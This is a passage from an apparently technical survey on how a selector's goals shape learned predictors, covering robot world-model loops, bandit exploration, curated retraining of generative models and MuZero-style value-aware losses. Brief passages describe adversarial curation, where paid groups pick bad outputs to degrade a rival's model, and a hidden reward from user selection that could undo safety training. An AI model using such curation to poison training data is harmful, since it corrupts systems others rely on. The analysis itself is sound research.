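Recent experiments use the same kind of loop on real robots. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a shift from training a policy inside a fixed world model to improving the model and the policy together.

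In *VLAW* (2026), Guo, Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm on five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, scooping snacks and wiping a whiteboard. Their predictor forecasts video of what will happen when the arm makes given movements. In each of two rounds, the team ran the current policy 50 times per kind of task and trained the predictor on all the runs, including failures. They then ran the policy inside the predictor to generate 500 imagined runs per task. A separate reward model picked out the successful ones, and the team trained the policy on those together with the real successes.

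The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and the imagined runs accounted for 11.6 of those points. The team also replayed 50 recorded interactions in the predictor, 20 of which had failed in reality. A predictor trained on expert demonstrations wrongly showed success in 11 of those 20. After training on the policy's own runs, it did so in one, but it showed four real successes as failures, up from two.

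This design keeps the goal out of the predictor's loss. The team discarded failures from the policy's training data but kept them in the predictor's, so selecting by outcome didn't bias the forecasts. They also continued training the predictor on a large, older collection of robot data to preserve the predictor's breadth. That collection plays a similar role to Ross and Bagnell's exploration distribution, though without the even split their theorem requires.

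Other robot loops had mixed results. *World-Gymnast* (2026) updated a world model with about 100 real runs per task and trained a policy inside it, which raised the policy's success rate at closing a drawer to 95%. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two world models in the same improvement procedure, measuring each success rate over 25 trials. The success rate at collecting pens rose from 72% to 88% with the first model but fell to 64% with the second. That fall is only two trials and may be chance, but the second model also brought no improvement at packing boxes, while the first raised the rate from 40% to 60%. Both loops had the same starting policy and the same amount of real data, so the difference in results came from the quality of the predictor.

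### A greedy selector that gives up too soon

Suppose one option is known to succeed 50% of the time, and a new option has an unknown success rate that is actually 70%. The selector tries the new option once and then always picks the option with the higher forecast. The trial fails with probability 0.3, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of the new option's success rate is 0. The selector then never tries it again, so the forecast stays at 0 and the loop loses an average of 0.2 successes per trial from then on.

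The selector can drop the new option even after a successful first trial, because it does so as soon as the option's failures outnumber its successes. For an option with a 70% success rate, the probability that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. The predictor can represent the true rates exactly and fits its record perfectly, and the ranking follows the forecasts correctly, so the loop lacks only exploration. In Theorem 4.1, c is infinite if the exploration distribution never tries the new option and 2 if it tries both options equally often.

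Exploring at a fixed rate is enough to correct the mistake. If the selector tries the new option in one round out of ten, regardless of the forecasts, the option can recover from a failed first trial. Its successes will outnumber its failures after an average of five more trials, or about 50 rounds.

Such failures are common in bandit problems, where a selector repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the results. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that, for any finite set of possible reward patterns, greedy choice succeeds in the long run only if the problem is easy for almost any algorithm. Greedy choice tends to fail on the usual kinds of bandit problem. It succeeds more often when circumstances vary from one choice to the next, such as when each choice is for a different patient, because the variation provides some of the exploration.

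The problem is worse when inputs lie on a continuous scale. Suppose a firm's sales are 10 + 10x plus noise, where x is the size of its advertising campaign, and the campaign costs x²/2. The best size is 10, with an average profit of 110 − 50 = 60. If the firm's predictor has settled on 35 + 5x, the best size appears to be 5. At that size, forecast sales and true average sales are both 60, so the results don't contradict the predictor, but the average profit is only 47.5.

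Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) analyse this example in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*. They prove that a Bayesian learner with a well-specified straight-line model generally fails to learn the true slope if it chooses its own inputs. The result requires that the input choice vary smoothly with the learner's beliefs and respond to changes in the estimated slope that leave the forecast at the current input unchanged. For almost every true line that meets these conditions, the estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability 1.

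A trial adds information about the slope in proportion to the square of its distance from the average past input. As the estimates settle, the inputs bunch together, so the total information from all future trials is finite. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise and prior beliefs, but it covers automated systems that maximise only the next payoff, as many selectors do.

A selector can leave its predictor wrong even if it values information for its future usefulness and pursues its goal perfectly. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that the same failure occurs under the best possible policy for any discount factor below 1. Near a settled belief, the selector would lose more by experimenting further than it would gain, so the best policy stops experimenting before the predictor learns the truth. Outside data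 or compulsory experiments could change the result, and an exploration distribution provides both.

A selector can also explore by being optimistic, scoring each option by the highest value that the data leave plausible. After one failure, the new option scores 0.95, the highest success rate that still gives a failure at least a 5% chance, so the selector tries it again. The score would drop below 0.5 only if the first five trials all failed, which has a probability of 0.2%. Standard optimistic selectors also raise the scores of neglected options over time, so they never drop an option for good.

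*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits UCB-VI, an optimistic method, as the first to achieve nearly the lowest possible long-run regret while learning from its own actions. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines optimistic planning with plain likelihood training. Its regret bound barely grows with the length of a run if the run's total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the system's rules don't change during the run. The steep growth of Ross and Bagnell's factor H is therefore avoidable under these conditions.

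### A straight line that never finds the peak

In the temperature example, the yields at settings 0 to 4 are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. Suppose the loop starts with readings at 0, 1 and 4, and the selector then tests whichever setting has the highest forecast.

If the predictor can fit a quadratic, the three readings determine the true curve. The highest forecast is at 2, and the next test gives a yield of 4, the best possible.

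A straight line is highest at one end. The line fitted to the three readings falls from 1.4 at temperature 0 to 0.5 at temperature 4, so the selector tests 0 and gets a yield of 0. As long as all later yields are 0, the fitted line falls if the average tested temperature is above 1 and rises if it is below 1. If the selector picks the coldest temperature when the line is flat, the tests repeat the pattern 0, 0, 0, 4. All of them yield 0, and the selector never tries temperature 2. The reading of 3 at temperature 1, which was in the record from the start, has no lasting effect.

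Exploration doesn't repair this loop, but it does give a warning. Suppose half of all tests are spread evenly over the five settings. The record then contains many yields of 4, but the fitted line still peaks at an end, and the selector's own choices still yield 0. Without exploration, the record fills with zeros that a flat line fits well, and the average squared error is about 0.09 after 100 tests, whereas with exploration it stays near 2.4 however long the loop runs. This persistent error is the second outcome in Ross and Bagnell's guarantee, a sign that the class contains no good model.

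The best-fitting model in an adequate class must be accurate where decisions depend on it, though the class doesn't have to contain the true model. Low average error doesn't ensure this accuracy. In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023), Vemula, Song and colleagues built a test with two candidate models. One was right everywhere except at the first decision, which largely determined performance, and the other was right only at that decision. Likelihood training always selected the model that was wrong about the first decision.

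Misspecification can also make part of the regret grow in proportion to time. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) shows this for a controller that keeps exploring and treats its fitted model as true, even though the model's assumed structure is slightly wrong. For short runs, the approximate structure can still be better than learning from scratch. The paper suggests also fitting an unrestricted model and switching to it once it becomes more accurate.

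Other parts of the loop can compensate for some of the predictor's errors. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) extends Ross and Bagnell's approach to cases where no model of the system has low error. The loop can still find a good policy if a separate reward model learns which actual rewards correspond to the states that the faulty model predicts.

### Planning too little or too much

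A selector that plans badly gains little from a perfect predictor. In the reactor example, a selector that ranks actions by the next day's yield runs the reactor hot and then keeps running it on a worn bed. Even with correct forecasts, its total is 2.8 instead of 6. The theorem includes this loss in ε_oc, and better data would not reduce it.

Thorough planning in an imperfect model carries the opposite risk, because the planner searches the whole model for low costs and may find them where the model is wrong. An exact search can also be slow, since its running time may grow exponentially with the number of steps ahead.

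Vemula and colleagues therefore replaced the full search with something closer to a policy-improvement step. Their planner uses only states drawn from the exploration distribution, and accepts a policy once the model predicts that changing any single action in those states wouldn't help much. When they reran the helicopter task, this method found better policies than Ross and Bagnell's method did from the same amount of real data, with far less computation. It also did better in a maze where rewards were rare, because the planner didn't exploit errors in parts of the model far from the exploration data. However, it depends more on good exploration, because c now multiplies the planner's error as well as the model's.

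### Where the goal is when the loop succeeds

With enough exploration, an adequate model class and a competent planner, the predictor and selector together perform approximate policy iteration. The goal remains in how the selector scores forecasts and plans. A selector that optimizes for failures could use the same forecasts to pick a different option.

The goal does, however, affect where the predictor is accurate. The advertising firm's predictor is exactly right at the campaign size the firm uses, but it predicts sales of 35 with no campaign, when they would really be 10. A new manager who wanted to cut advertising would get a badly wrong forecast from a predictor that had looked reliable for years.

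The exploration distribution determines how far this accuracy extends. Ross and Bagnell recommend one close to the states and actions of a near-optimal policy, since this keeps c small. The exploration data then depend on the goal too. A predictor used by selectors with different goals needs broader exploration, which makes c larger for each selector. If the data are spread evenly over ten regions and each selector's best policy stays in one of them, c is at least 10 for every selector.

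## When the predictor also learns which experiments get chosen

So far, the predictor has forecast only the outcomes of experiments that someone else picked. Many real records also include the choices. A laboratory notebook lists what the chemist decided to try and what happened, and an AI agent's log lists its actions and their results. A predictor trained on whole records learns to forecast the choices too, which gives the selector's goal a second way to influence the predictor.

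### A second term in the likelihood

The log loss on a whole record is the sum of two parts:

loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier records; θ) − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier records; θ)

The second part is the familiar loss on outcomes. The first part cancelled in earlier sections because θ described only how outcomes depend on experiments. Now some of the weights in θ predict the choice of experiment, so the first part has its own gradient, and following it makes the predictor imitate the selector.

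After three rounds of the catalyst example, the notebook contains 10 trials of A and 30 of B. The best-fitting table that ignores the order of the trials gives B a 75% chance of being next. If the selector had instead chosen trials to find failures, and A had kept failing more often than B, the later trials would have gone to A and the table would give A the 75% chance. Apart from noise, the two predictors would give matching estimates of how often each catalyst works, but opposite forecasts of which one the chemist tries next.

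A forecast of which experiment will be chosen only describes the laboratory. It functions as a preference once someone uses it to make the choice, for example by letting a language model write the next notebook entry and then running the experiment in that entry.

### How the preference compounds

Suppose the predictor proposes experiment x with probability pₜ(x), and the selector runs some of the proposals, accepting each with a probability proportional to a weight w(x). In a large record of the experiments that were run, the share of x is then pₜ(x) · w(x), divided by the sum of the same product over all experiments. Call that sum Zₜ. A table trained by likelihood reproduces the shares in its record, so the next predictor is

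pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · w(x) / Zₜ

Each round multiplies every option's probability by its weight and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows three options that start out equally likely.

| Weight | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/21 | 1/1057 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 4/21 | 32/1057 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 4/7 | 16/21 | 1024/1057 |

The selector always accepts the third option four times as readily as the first. But the predictor proposes the third option 16 times as often as the first after two rounds, and 1,024 times as often after five. If the laboratory then removed the selector and ran every proposal, the predictor would keep proposing the options in the same proportions.

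The effect compounds only because each round's proposals come from the latest predictor. If a person kept proposing the three options equally often, every retrained predictor would forecast 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Keeping old records slows the process but doesn't reverse it. With equal numbers of records from both rounds, the shares after the second round would be 2/21, 5/21 and 14/21.

### The theorem on curated retraining

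Users of image generators often see four versions of a picture and pick one to enlarge, and some public training sets consist of the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model is repeatedly trained on such picks. In each round, the model generates K samples, a person picks one with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the sample's reward, and the next model is fit to the picked samples by maximum likelihood.

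As K grows, this approaches the update above with w = eʳ. A smaller K makes the selection weaker. With pairs (K = 2), the three options would have shares of 23%, 33% and 44% after one round, compared with 14%, 29% and 57% with large batches.

The average weight of the model's outputs rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K · (variance of the weights) / (highest weight)

For the three options and a large K, this guarantees a rise of at least 0.39, and the actual rise is 0.67, from 2.33 to 3. The model stops improving only when all its outputs have the same reward. In the limit, it produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as in the first model.

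The training never uses the reward function or the rejected samples. With large K, t rounds still produce the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to increase a reward and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The equivalent penalty has strength 1/t, so it weakens with every round.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent any distribution and fits the picked samples perfectly. It also assumes that the reward function stays the same and has an upper limit, and that the first model gives some probability to outputs that reach this limit. The loop can amplify only what the first model already produces, because an option that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its weight.

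Mixing in data from a fixed source limits the drift. If half of each round's data came from the original equal mix, the three options would settle at about 20%, 26% and 54%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight still ends up higher than in the fixed source, but that the model stays within a set distance of that source if curated samples make up less than 1/K of the data.

They tested this on a model that generates small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model produced 50,000 pictures and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the training pictures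 were real, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

### A language model trained on its own valid plans

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop with Qwen3 4B, a small open language model. They used three kinds of planning problem: rearranging stacks of blocks, scheduling the work of Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For each kind, the model tried to solve 1,000 tasks and a program checked its plans. The team kept the shortest valid plan found so far for each task, then trained the next generation of the model on these plans and the reasoning that led to them.

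| Domain | Tasks solved by the base model | Tasks solved by generation 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52 | 154 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41 | 206 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 33 | 97 | 196% |

The numbers are averages over three runs. Some of the gain could come from recall, because the team tested each generation on the same tasks that supplied the training plans. Recall probably doesn't explain all of it, since later generations also found longer plans. In the blocks domain, the base model's plans mostly had 20 steps or fewer, while generation 5 found many with up to 35.

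Selection accounts for most but not all of the improvement there. When trained on every plan, valid or not, the model solved 79 blocks tasks after five generations. With selection it solved 154, although it trained on 356 examples instead of 4,017.

Corrêa and colleagues also prove that this kind of training is a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by the output's reward, then averages the results. If valid plans have a reward of 1 and invalid plans 0, the invalid plans add nothing, and the average equals the likelihood gradient on the valid plans multiplied by the share of plans that were valid. With 52 valid plans out of 1,000, the REINFORCE gradient points in the same direction as the likelihood gradient and is 0.052 times as long.

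Plans from earlier generations need a correction, because the current model might be more or less likely to write them than the earlier model was. The proof weights each plan by the probability the earlier model gave it, divided by the probability the current model gives it. The proof covers selection for validity, but not the further preference for short plans.

Although this loop trains the predictor only on likelihood, it does reinforcement learning with a reward that isn't written into the loss. Corrêa and colleagues see a safety risk when users decide which outputs of a public model spread and become training data, because those choices act as a hidden reward that could work against the developer's safety training.

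### What carries over to experiments

Both studies use outcome selection on a model's own outputs. The model produces a picture or a plan, a judge inspects the finished output, and the loop drops whatever the judge rejects. But in input selection, the outcomes come from the world and the operators record all of them. The update therefore applies to the predictor's proposals, which are its own outputs, but not to its forecasts of what each experiment will do.

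Suppose the three options work in 10%, 20% and 40% of trials, and the selector accepts proposals in proportion to those rates. After two rounds, the predictor proposes the options with probabilities 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. With enough data, its forecasts for the individual options are still 10%, 20% and 40%. But its forecast for the laboratory's next trial, when the option isn't specified, rises from 23% to 30% after the first round and 35% after the second. The 35% forecast is correct for this laboratory but too high for an option picked at random, which would work 23% of the time.

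The theorem also assumes fixed weights, whereas a selector that ranks experiments by their forecasts changes its weights as results come in. A run of failures with the third option would lower its weight and could reverse the drift. But if a good option fails early by chance, the predictor also proposes it less often each round, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

Operators can also reintroduce outcome selection without removing any records. They might ask a predictor of whole records which experiment the laboratory ran, given that it succeeded. By Bayes' rule, each option's probability is proportional to its share of the record times its success rate. If the three options are equally common in the record, their probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so one query has the same effect as one round of selection. Running the suggested experiments, retraining and asking again would repeat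 the update.

### When training on successes fails

Huang, Wan and colleagues found in *Keep or Roll Back?* (November 2026) that training a policy on its own successes can make it worse. They took a policy that controls a simulated robot arm and trained it further on its successful attempts to put a can of soup in a basket. Its success rate fell by 27 percentage points over 120 test conditions. In smaller tests with three different learning rates, it fell by 13 to 30 points.

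Training the same policy on the original demonstrations raised its success rate by 31 points. An equal mix of demonstrations and the robot's own attempts raised it by 6 points, which could be chance. When the team passed the demonstrations through the same processing steps as the attempts, the policy still gained 25 points. The loss therefore came from the attempts themselves, not the processing.

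Some policies did improve in later loops on this and two similar tasks. The team trained 45 policies only on attempts that a classifier had labelled successful, and 12 of them passed an independent test for improvement, gaining about 15 points on average.

The bound on curated retraining suggests one reason for the poor results. Selection can improve a policy only where its attempts differ in reward. Huang and colleagues grouped recorded attempts by starting position, six to a group, and in 93% of the groups all six had the same outcome. Keeping only the successes therefore mostly repeats positions the robot can already handle, and adds no examples from positions where every attempt failed. This would explain why a policy doesn't improve, but not why it gets worse. The theorem rules out a decline only if the fit is perfect, and a large network trained on a limited number of attempts doesn't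 meet that condition.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes a robot policy that became more robust by imitating its own successes. The new training data came only from environments where the policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so selecting successes meant leaving out failures from the same environments. Training also included 10% of the policy's original training data to prevent forgetting.

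Selection also rewards whatever the judge accepts, which may include failures. In one round of the robot-arm loop, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. In some of them, the gripper was still holding the object at the edge of the basket, which looks much like a finished task.

Choosing training data by its true score may not prevent a policy from doing worse in places it wasn't trained on. In a driving simulation, Huang and colleagues had a policy propose 20 routes for each scene, then retrained it on the best one. Even when they picked the best route by its true score, the retrained policy did worse in a city that the training data left out.

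The simple update also assumes that everyone who selects has the same goal. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies the case where a company pays people to pick bad outputs from a rival's model. The honest users' average reward still increases if their weights and the paid group's weights rise and fall together, but it may fall if the weights are opposed. Mixing in real data is not enough to prevent this.

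In the three-option example, suppose the second group has the opposite weights of 4, 2 and 1. If this group makes fewer than a fifth of the selections, the third option still ends up with all the proposals. If it makes half of them, the first and third options end up with half the proposals each, and the option that both groups rank second disappears. A notebook shared by chemists with opposed goals could have the same effect on a predictor that proposes experiments.

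### Training only on outcomes

One way to keep the selector's goal out of the predictor is to delete the part of the loss that scores its forecast of the next experiment. The predictor still receives as input the experiment the laboratory ran, but training scores only its forecast of the outcome, so no gradient pushes it to imitate the selector. A table trained this way doesn't forecast the next experiment, so nobody can sample proposals from it.

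Written records make it harder to separate outcomes from choices. A notebook entry such as "yield up to 60%, so we are staying with B" reports an outcome and a choice in the same sentence, and a language model trained on it learns both. The operators would have to store outcomes in separate fields and train only on those fields.

Even a clean separation leaves a problem if the selector knew something that isn't in the record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The record lists which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

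Every opened box in the training data contained the prize, so a predictor trained only on outcomes forecasts the prize with certainty whether box 1 or box 2 is opened. If someone without the expert's knowledge picks the box, the true chance of finding the prize is one half. This is the same error as with catalyst C, where the chemist tested only clear batches and didn't record their appearance.

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the new choice as an intervention, meaning an act from outside that carries no information about where the prize is. The predictor keeps its original belief that each box is equally likely to hold the prize, and only then works out what opening box 1 would reveal:

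½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

This calculation requires knowing the causal structure. If opening a box put the prize inside, the record would look the same, and the forecast of certain success would be right. A few trials with randomly chosen boxes would distinguish the two cases. The correction is unnecessary if the record contains everything relevant that the selector knew, as it does for a program that ranks experiments using only earlier results.

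The same reasoning applies to asking which experiment the laboratory ran, given that it succeeded. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action. Treating the desired result as an observation gives the predictor false information about hidden facts, such as where the prize is.

### Naming the selector

Operators could instead keep the choices in the training data and label each one with the name of the selector that made it, much as the Scientist AI design labels claims with their sources. The data would then show that chemist S ran option 3, and the predictor would learn that S does so in four cases out of seven, which is a fact about S and not about which option is best.

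Naming who chose each experiment helps with the hidden-knowledge problem. "The expert opened box 1" is good evidence that the prize is there, but "a visitor opened box 1" is not. To use this difference, the predictor needs either records of choices by people who didn't know where the prize was or information about what each selector knew.

Even with names, the predictor can learn to imitate S, because forecasting S's choices accurately still raises the likelihood. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on marked statements should keep enough information to recover a language model's ordinary next-word forecasts. If so, an operator could ask which experiment S would choose next, run it and add the result to the record under S's name. The shares would go from 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 to 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, as they would without names.

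Marking works better if the record also separates proposals from decisions. Suppose the predictor proposes the three options 100, 200 and 400 times in the second round, and S accepts 20%, 40% and 80% of them. The laboratory then runs 20, 80 and 320 experiments. If the record lists only these 420 runs under S's name, S appears to prefer the third option to the first by 16 to 1. If it also lists the 280 refusals and names the predictor as the source of the proposals, the acceptance rates show the true preference of 4 to 1. The predictor can then learn S's preference without exaggerating it. However, the proposals will keep drifting unless the operators draw them from a source that doesn't learn from S's decisions, such as the original equal mix.

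## Models trained on likelihood compared with models trained on reward

In the systems described so far, the goal affects the predictor only through its training data. Many reinforcement-learning systems instead include the goal in the model's loss, as decision-focused learning does for forecasts. Their models learn to predict rewards and values accurately and may leave out everything else. Comparing them with likelihood-trained predictors helps separate the effects of the loss from those of the data.

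### Value equivalence

To evaluate a policy π, a planner can start with any guess v of what each state is worth and improve it by looking one day ahead:

T_π v(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ · v(next state)]

The average covers the actions that π takes in state s and the states that may follow. Repeating this step, called a Bellman update, leads to the policy's true values.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if both models give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, even if the models differ in other ways.

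Larger sets of functions leave fewer possible models. Suppose a system has ten states and four actions, so a model of it has 400 transition probabilities. If the rewards are known and there are four policies, one for each action, each independent function in the set adds 40 constraints on these probabilities. Ten such functions determine all 400, leaving only the true model.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposed a weaker requirement, that the model give the right value for each policy. Even when this requirement covers all policies, several models can meet it, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real system. These models can differ in anything that doesn't affect rewards.

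For example, suppose a company has two plants with reactors like the chemist's, where a cool run yields 0.6 and a hot run yields 1 but wears out the catalyst bed. In plant 1, cool runs leave a toxic residue on nine days out of ten, and in plant 2 on one day in ten. The residue affects neither the yield nor the bed, and hot runs leave none. Every policy has the same value in both plants, so a model that is value equivalent for yield may treat the plants as identical. A predictor trained on records that mention the residue has to distinguish them. If it forecasts a 50% chance of residue in both, its log loss on the residue is 0.69 per cool day, compared with 0.33 for the correct forecasts.

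The difference matters when the goal changes. Suppose a new manager subtracts 0.5 from the day's yield whenever there is residue. A cool day is then worth 0.15 on average in plant 1 and 0.55 in plant 2. Running cool every day is still the best policy in plant 2, where it is worth 5.5. In plant 1, that policy is worth only 1.5, while alternating hot runs with regeneration is worth 5.26. The likelihood-trained predictor contains the information needed for both plans. A model that merged the plants would produce the same plan for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

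### MuZero's three losses

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it without giving it the rules of any game (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). It played Go, chess and shogi as well as an earlier program that had been given the rules.

MuZero turns past observations, such as images of a board, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network gives a policy and a value for each hidden state. Before every move, MuZero searches through sequences of actions inside this model, using 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games.

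During training, the program takes a recorded stretch of play, feeds the actual actions into the model, and adds up three losses over the next few steps:

- The reward loss compares the forecast reward with the observed one.
- The value loss compares the forecast value with the rewards that followed, plus the search's estimate of the value at a later step. In board games, the target is the final result.
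- The policy loss compares the network's policy with how often the search tried each action.

Suppose the chemist ran the original reactor hot and then regenerated the bed, and the search assigns a value of 6 to a fresh bed. The value target for the starting state is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.86. A forecast of 5.5 therefore has a squared error of 0.13. If the search used 40 of its 50 simulations on running cool and 10 on running hot, the policy target is 80% cool and 20% hot. An even policy has a log loss of 0.69, and a policy that matches the target has a log loss of 0.50.

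None of these losses compares a forecast with an observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the hidden state doesn't need to match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the observations. If MuZero ran the two plants to maximise yield, no loss would penalise it for leaving the residue out of its hidden state.

MuZero's reward and value losses are still prediction errors, so they don't bias the model towards good outcomes. They bring in the goal by making the model forecast reward and value. The policy loss does bias the network towards actions with high forecast values, because it trains the network to imitate a search that favours them. Training therefore builds the improvement step of policy iteration into MuZero's weights, whereas an experiment loop can keep that step outside the predictor.

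### The cases in between

Between plain likelihood training and value equivalence, designers can bring in the goal by degrees.

| Training | What the goal affects |
|---|---|
| Likelihood on neutral data | Nothing in training, only how someone uses the forecasts |
| Likelihood on data from a goal-driven selector | Which experiments are in the record |
| Likelihood with weights that favour goal-relevant inputs | How much each record counts |
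| Value-aware loss | Which forecasting errors count |
| Full value equivalence | What the model has to represent at all |

In the first two cases, likelihood training can still find the true model if the model class contains it and the data have full coverage. The true model is value equivalent for every goal.

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, use weights to bring in the goal. They consider the design of proteins, molecules and materials when no new measurements are available. A search program proposes designs, and a predictor fitted to a fixed data set scores them. As the search moves towards promising designs, it leaves the region where the forecasts are reliable. Their method, autofocusing, retrains the predictor in each round by maximising

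Σ [p_search(xᵢ) / p_data(xᵢ)] · log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

The ratio compares how often the search now proposes designs like xᵢ with how common they are in the data. Weights that undo selection have the same form, but these weights steer the fit towards the search's own distribution, which depends on the goal. For a given search distribution, the weight depends only on the design, not its measured result, so unlike counting successes twice, it doesn't bias the forecasts towards success.

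In the temperature example, suppose the only data are yields of 0, 3 and 4 at temperatures 0, 1 and 2, and the predictor can fit only a straight line. With equal weights, the line forecasts 6.3 at temperature 3, where the true yield is 3. If the search has moved towards the hot end and the three records have weights of 1, 4 and 16, the forecast falls to 5.6. But the forecast at temperature 0, where the true yield is 0, worsens from 0.3 to 1.0. The fit also becomes noisier, because the weighted records carry about as much information as 1.6 equally weighted ones.

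Fannjiang and Listgarten tested autofocusing on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. They used a model fitted to 21,263 known materials in place of real measurements. Autofocusing raised the median critical temperature of the top-scoring designs for all six search methods, from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvins for one and from 42.1 to 50.2 for another. The predictor didn't always become more accurate on those designs. For a third search method, the correlation between forecast and true temperatures fell from 0.92 to 0.65, yet the median rose from 43.4 to 71.4 kelvins. A likely reason is that the search moved further from the data, where designs are better but harder to forecast.

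*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a value-aware loss that Farahmand and colleagues published in 2017. The model still forecasts the next state, but the loss measures only the error in that state's expected value, in the worst case among a chosen set of value functions. Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and states 1, 2 and 3 are worth 4, 5 and 6. The expected value is 5. A model that always forecasts state 2 also gives 5, so its value-aware loss is zero for this value function, but its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to the states that occur. If a new goal rewarded only state 2, this model would forecast certain success for an action that never succeeds.

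Full value equivalence, as in MuZero, also removes the need to forecast recognisable states. This freedom helps most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues (2020) proved that likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. They also compared the two kinds of training on a maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when the models were most restricted. Both kinds learned from the same randomly chosen actions, so the difference came from the loss and not from a selector.

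Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that value-based losses as normally used, including MuZero's, don't always recover the correct model and value function. They propose corrections, and also find that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values accurately, but that learning a well-calibrated stochastic model still has advantages.

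### Better likelihood and worse control

Lambert and colleagues named the conflict between fitting the data and earning reward "objective mismatch". They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's likelihood with the reward earned by a controller that planned with it. Higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but likelihood on data spread across the whole range of states had no clear relation to reward.

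They also searched for a model that fits the data well but makes its controller perform badly. They started with a pole-balancing model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They then adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its weights, to lower the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. The controller's plans were similar with both models except at one moment, when a small difference between the models changed the outcome.

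That search proves that such models exist but doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them. The weak relation among the ordinary models is better evidence of a practical problem, at least on these two tasks. Both results are compatible with Ross and Bagnell's guarantee, because it multiplies even a small model error by a large factor.

As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to records close to the best trajectory. This improved control of the cart when data were scarce. But models trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because they were unreliable when the controller strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance.

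Later work confirms the mismatch and treats it as a general problem. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it, and classify the many proposed solutions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that overfitting a model to the current policy's data is often acceptable for a single task, but the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes.

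### The data channel in reward-trained models

The data still influences a model trained with a loss based on reward. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward that each MuZero agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually earned. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

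The forecasts for the policy that had collected the data were very accurate over short horizons but got steadily worse over longer ones. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for their own agents' behaviour. In all three games, the errors were larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose.

He and colleagues also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the forecasts there covered only five steps instead of ten.

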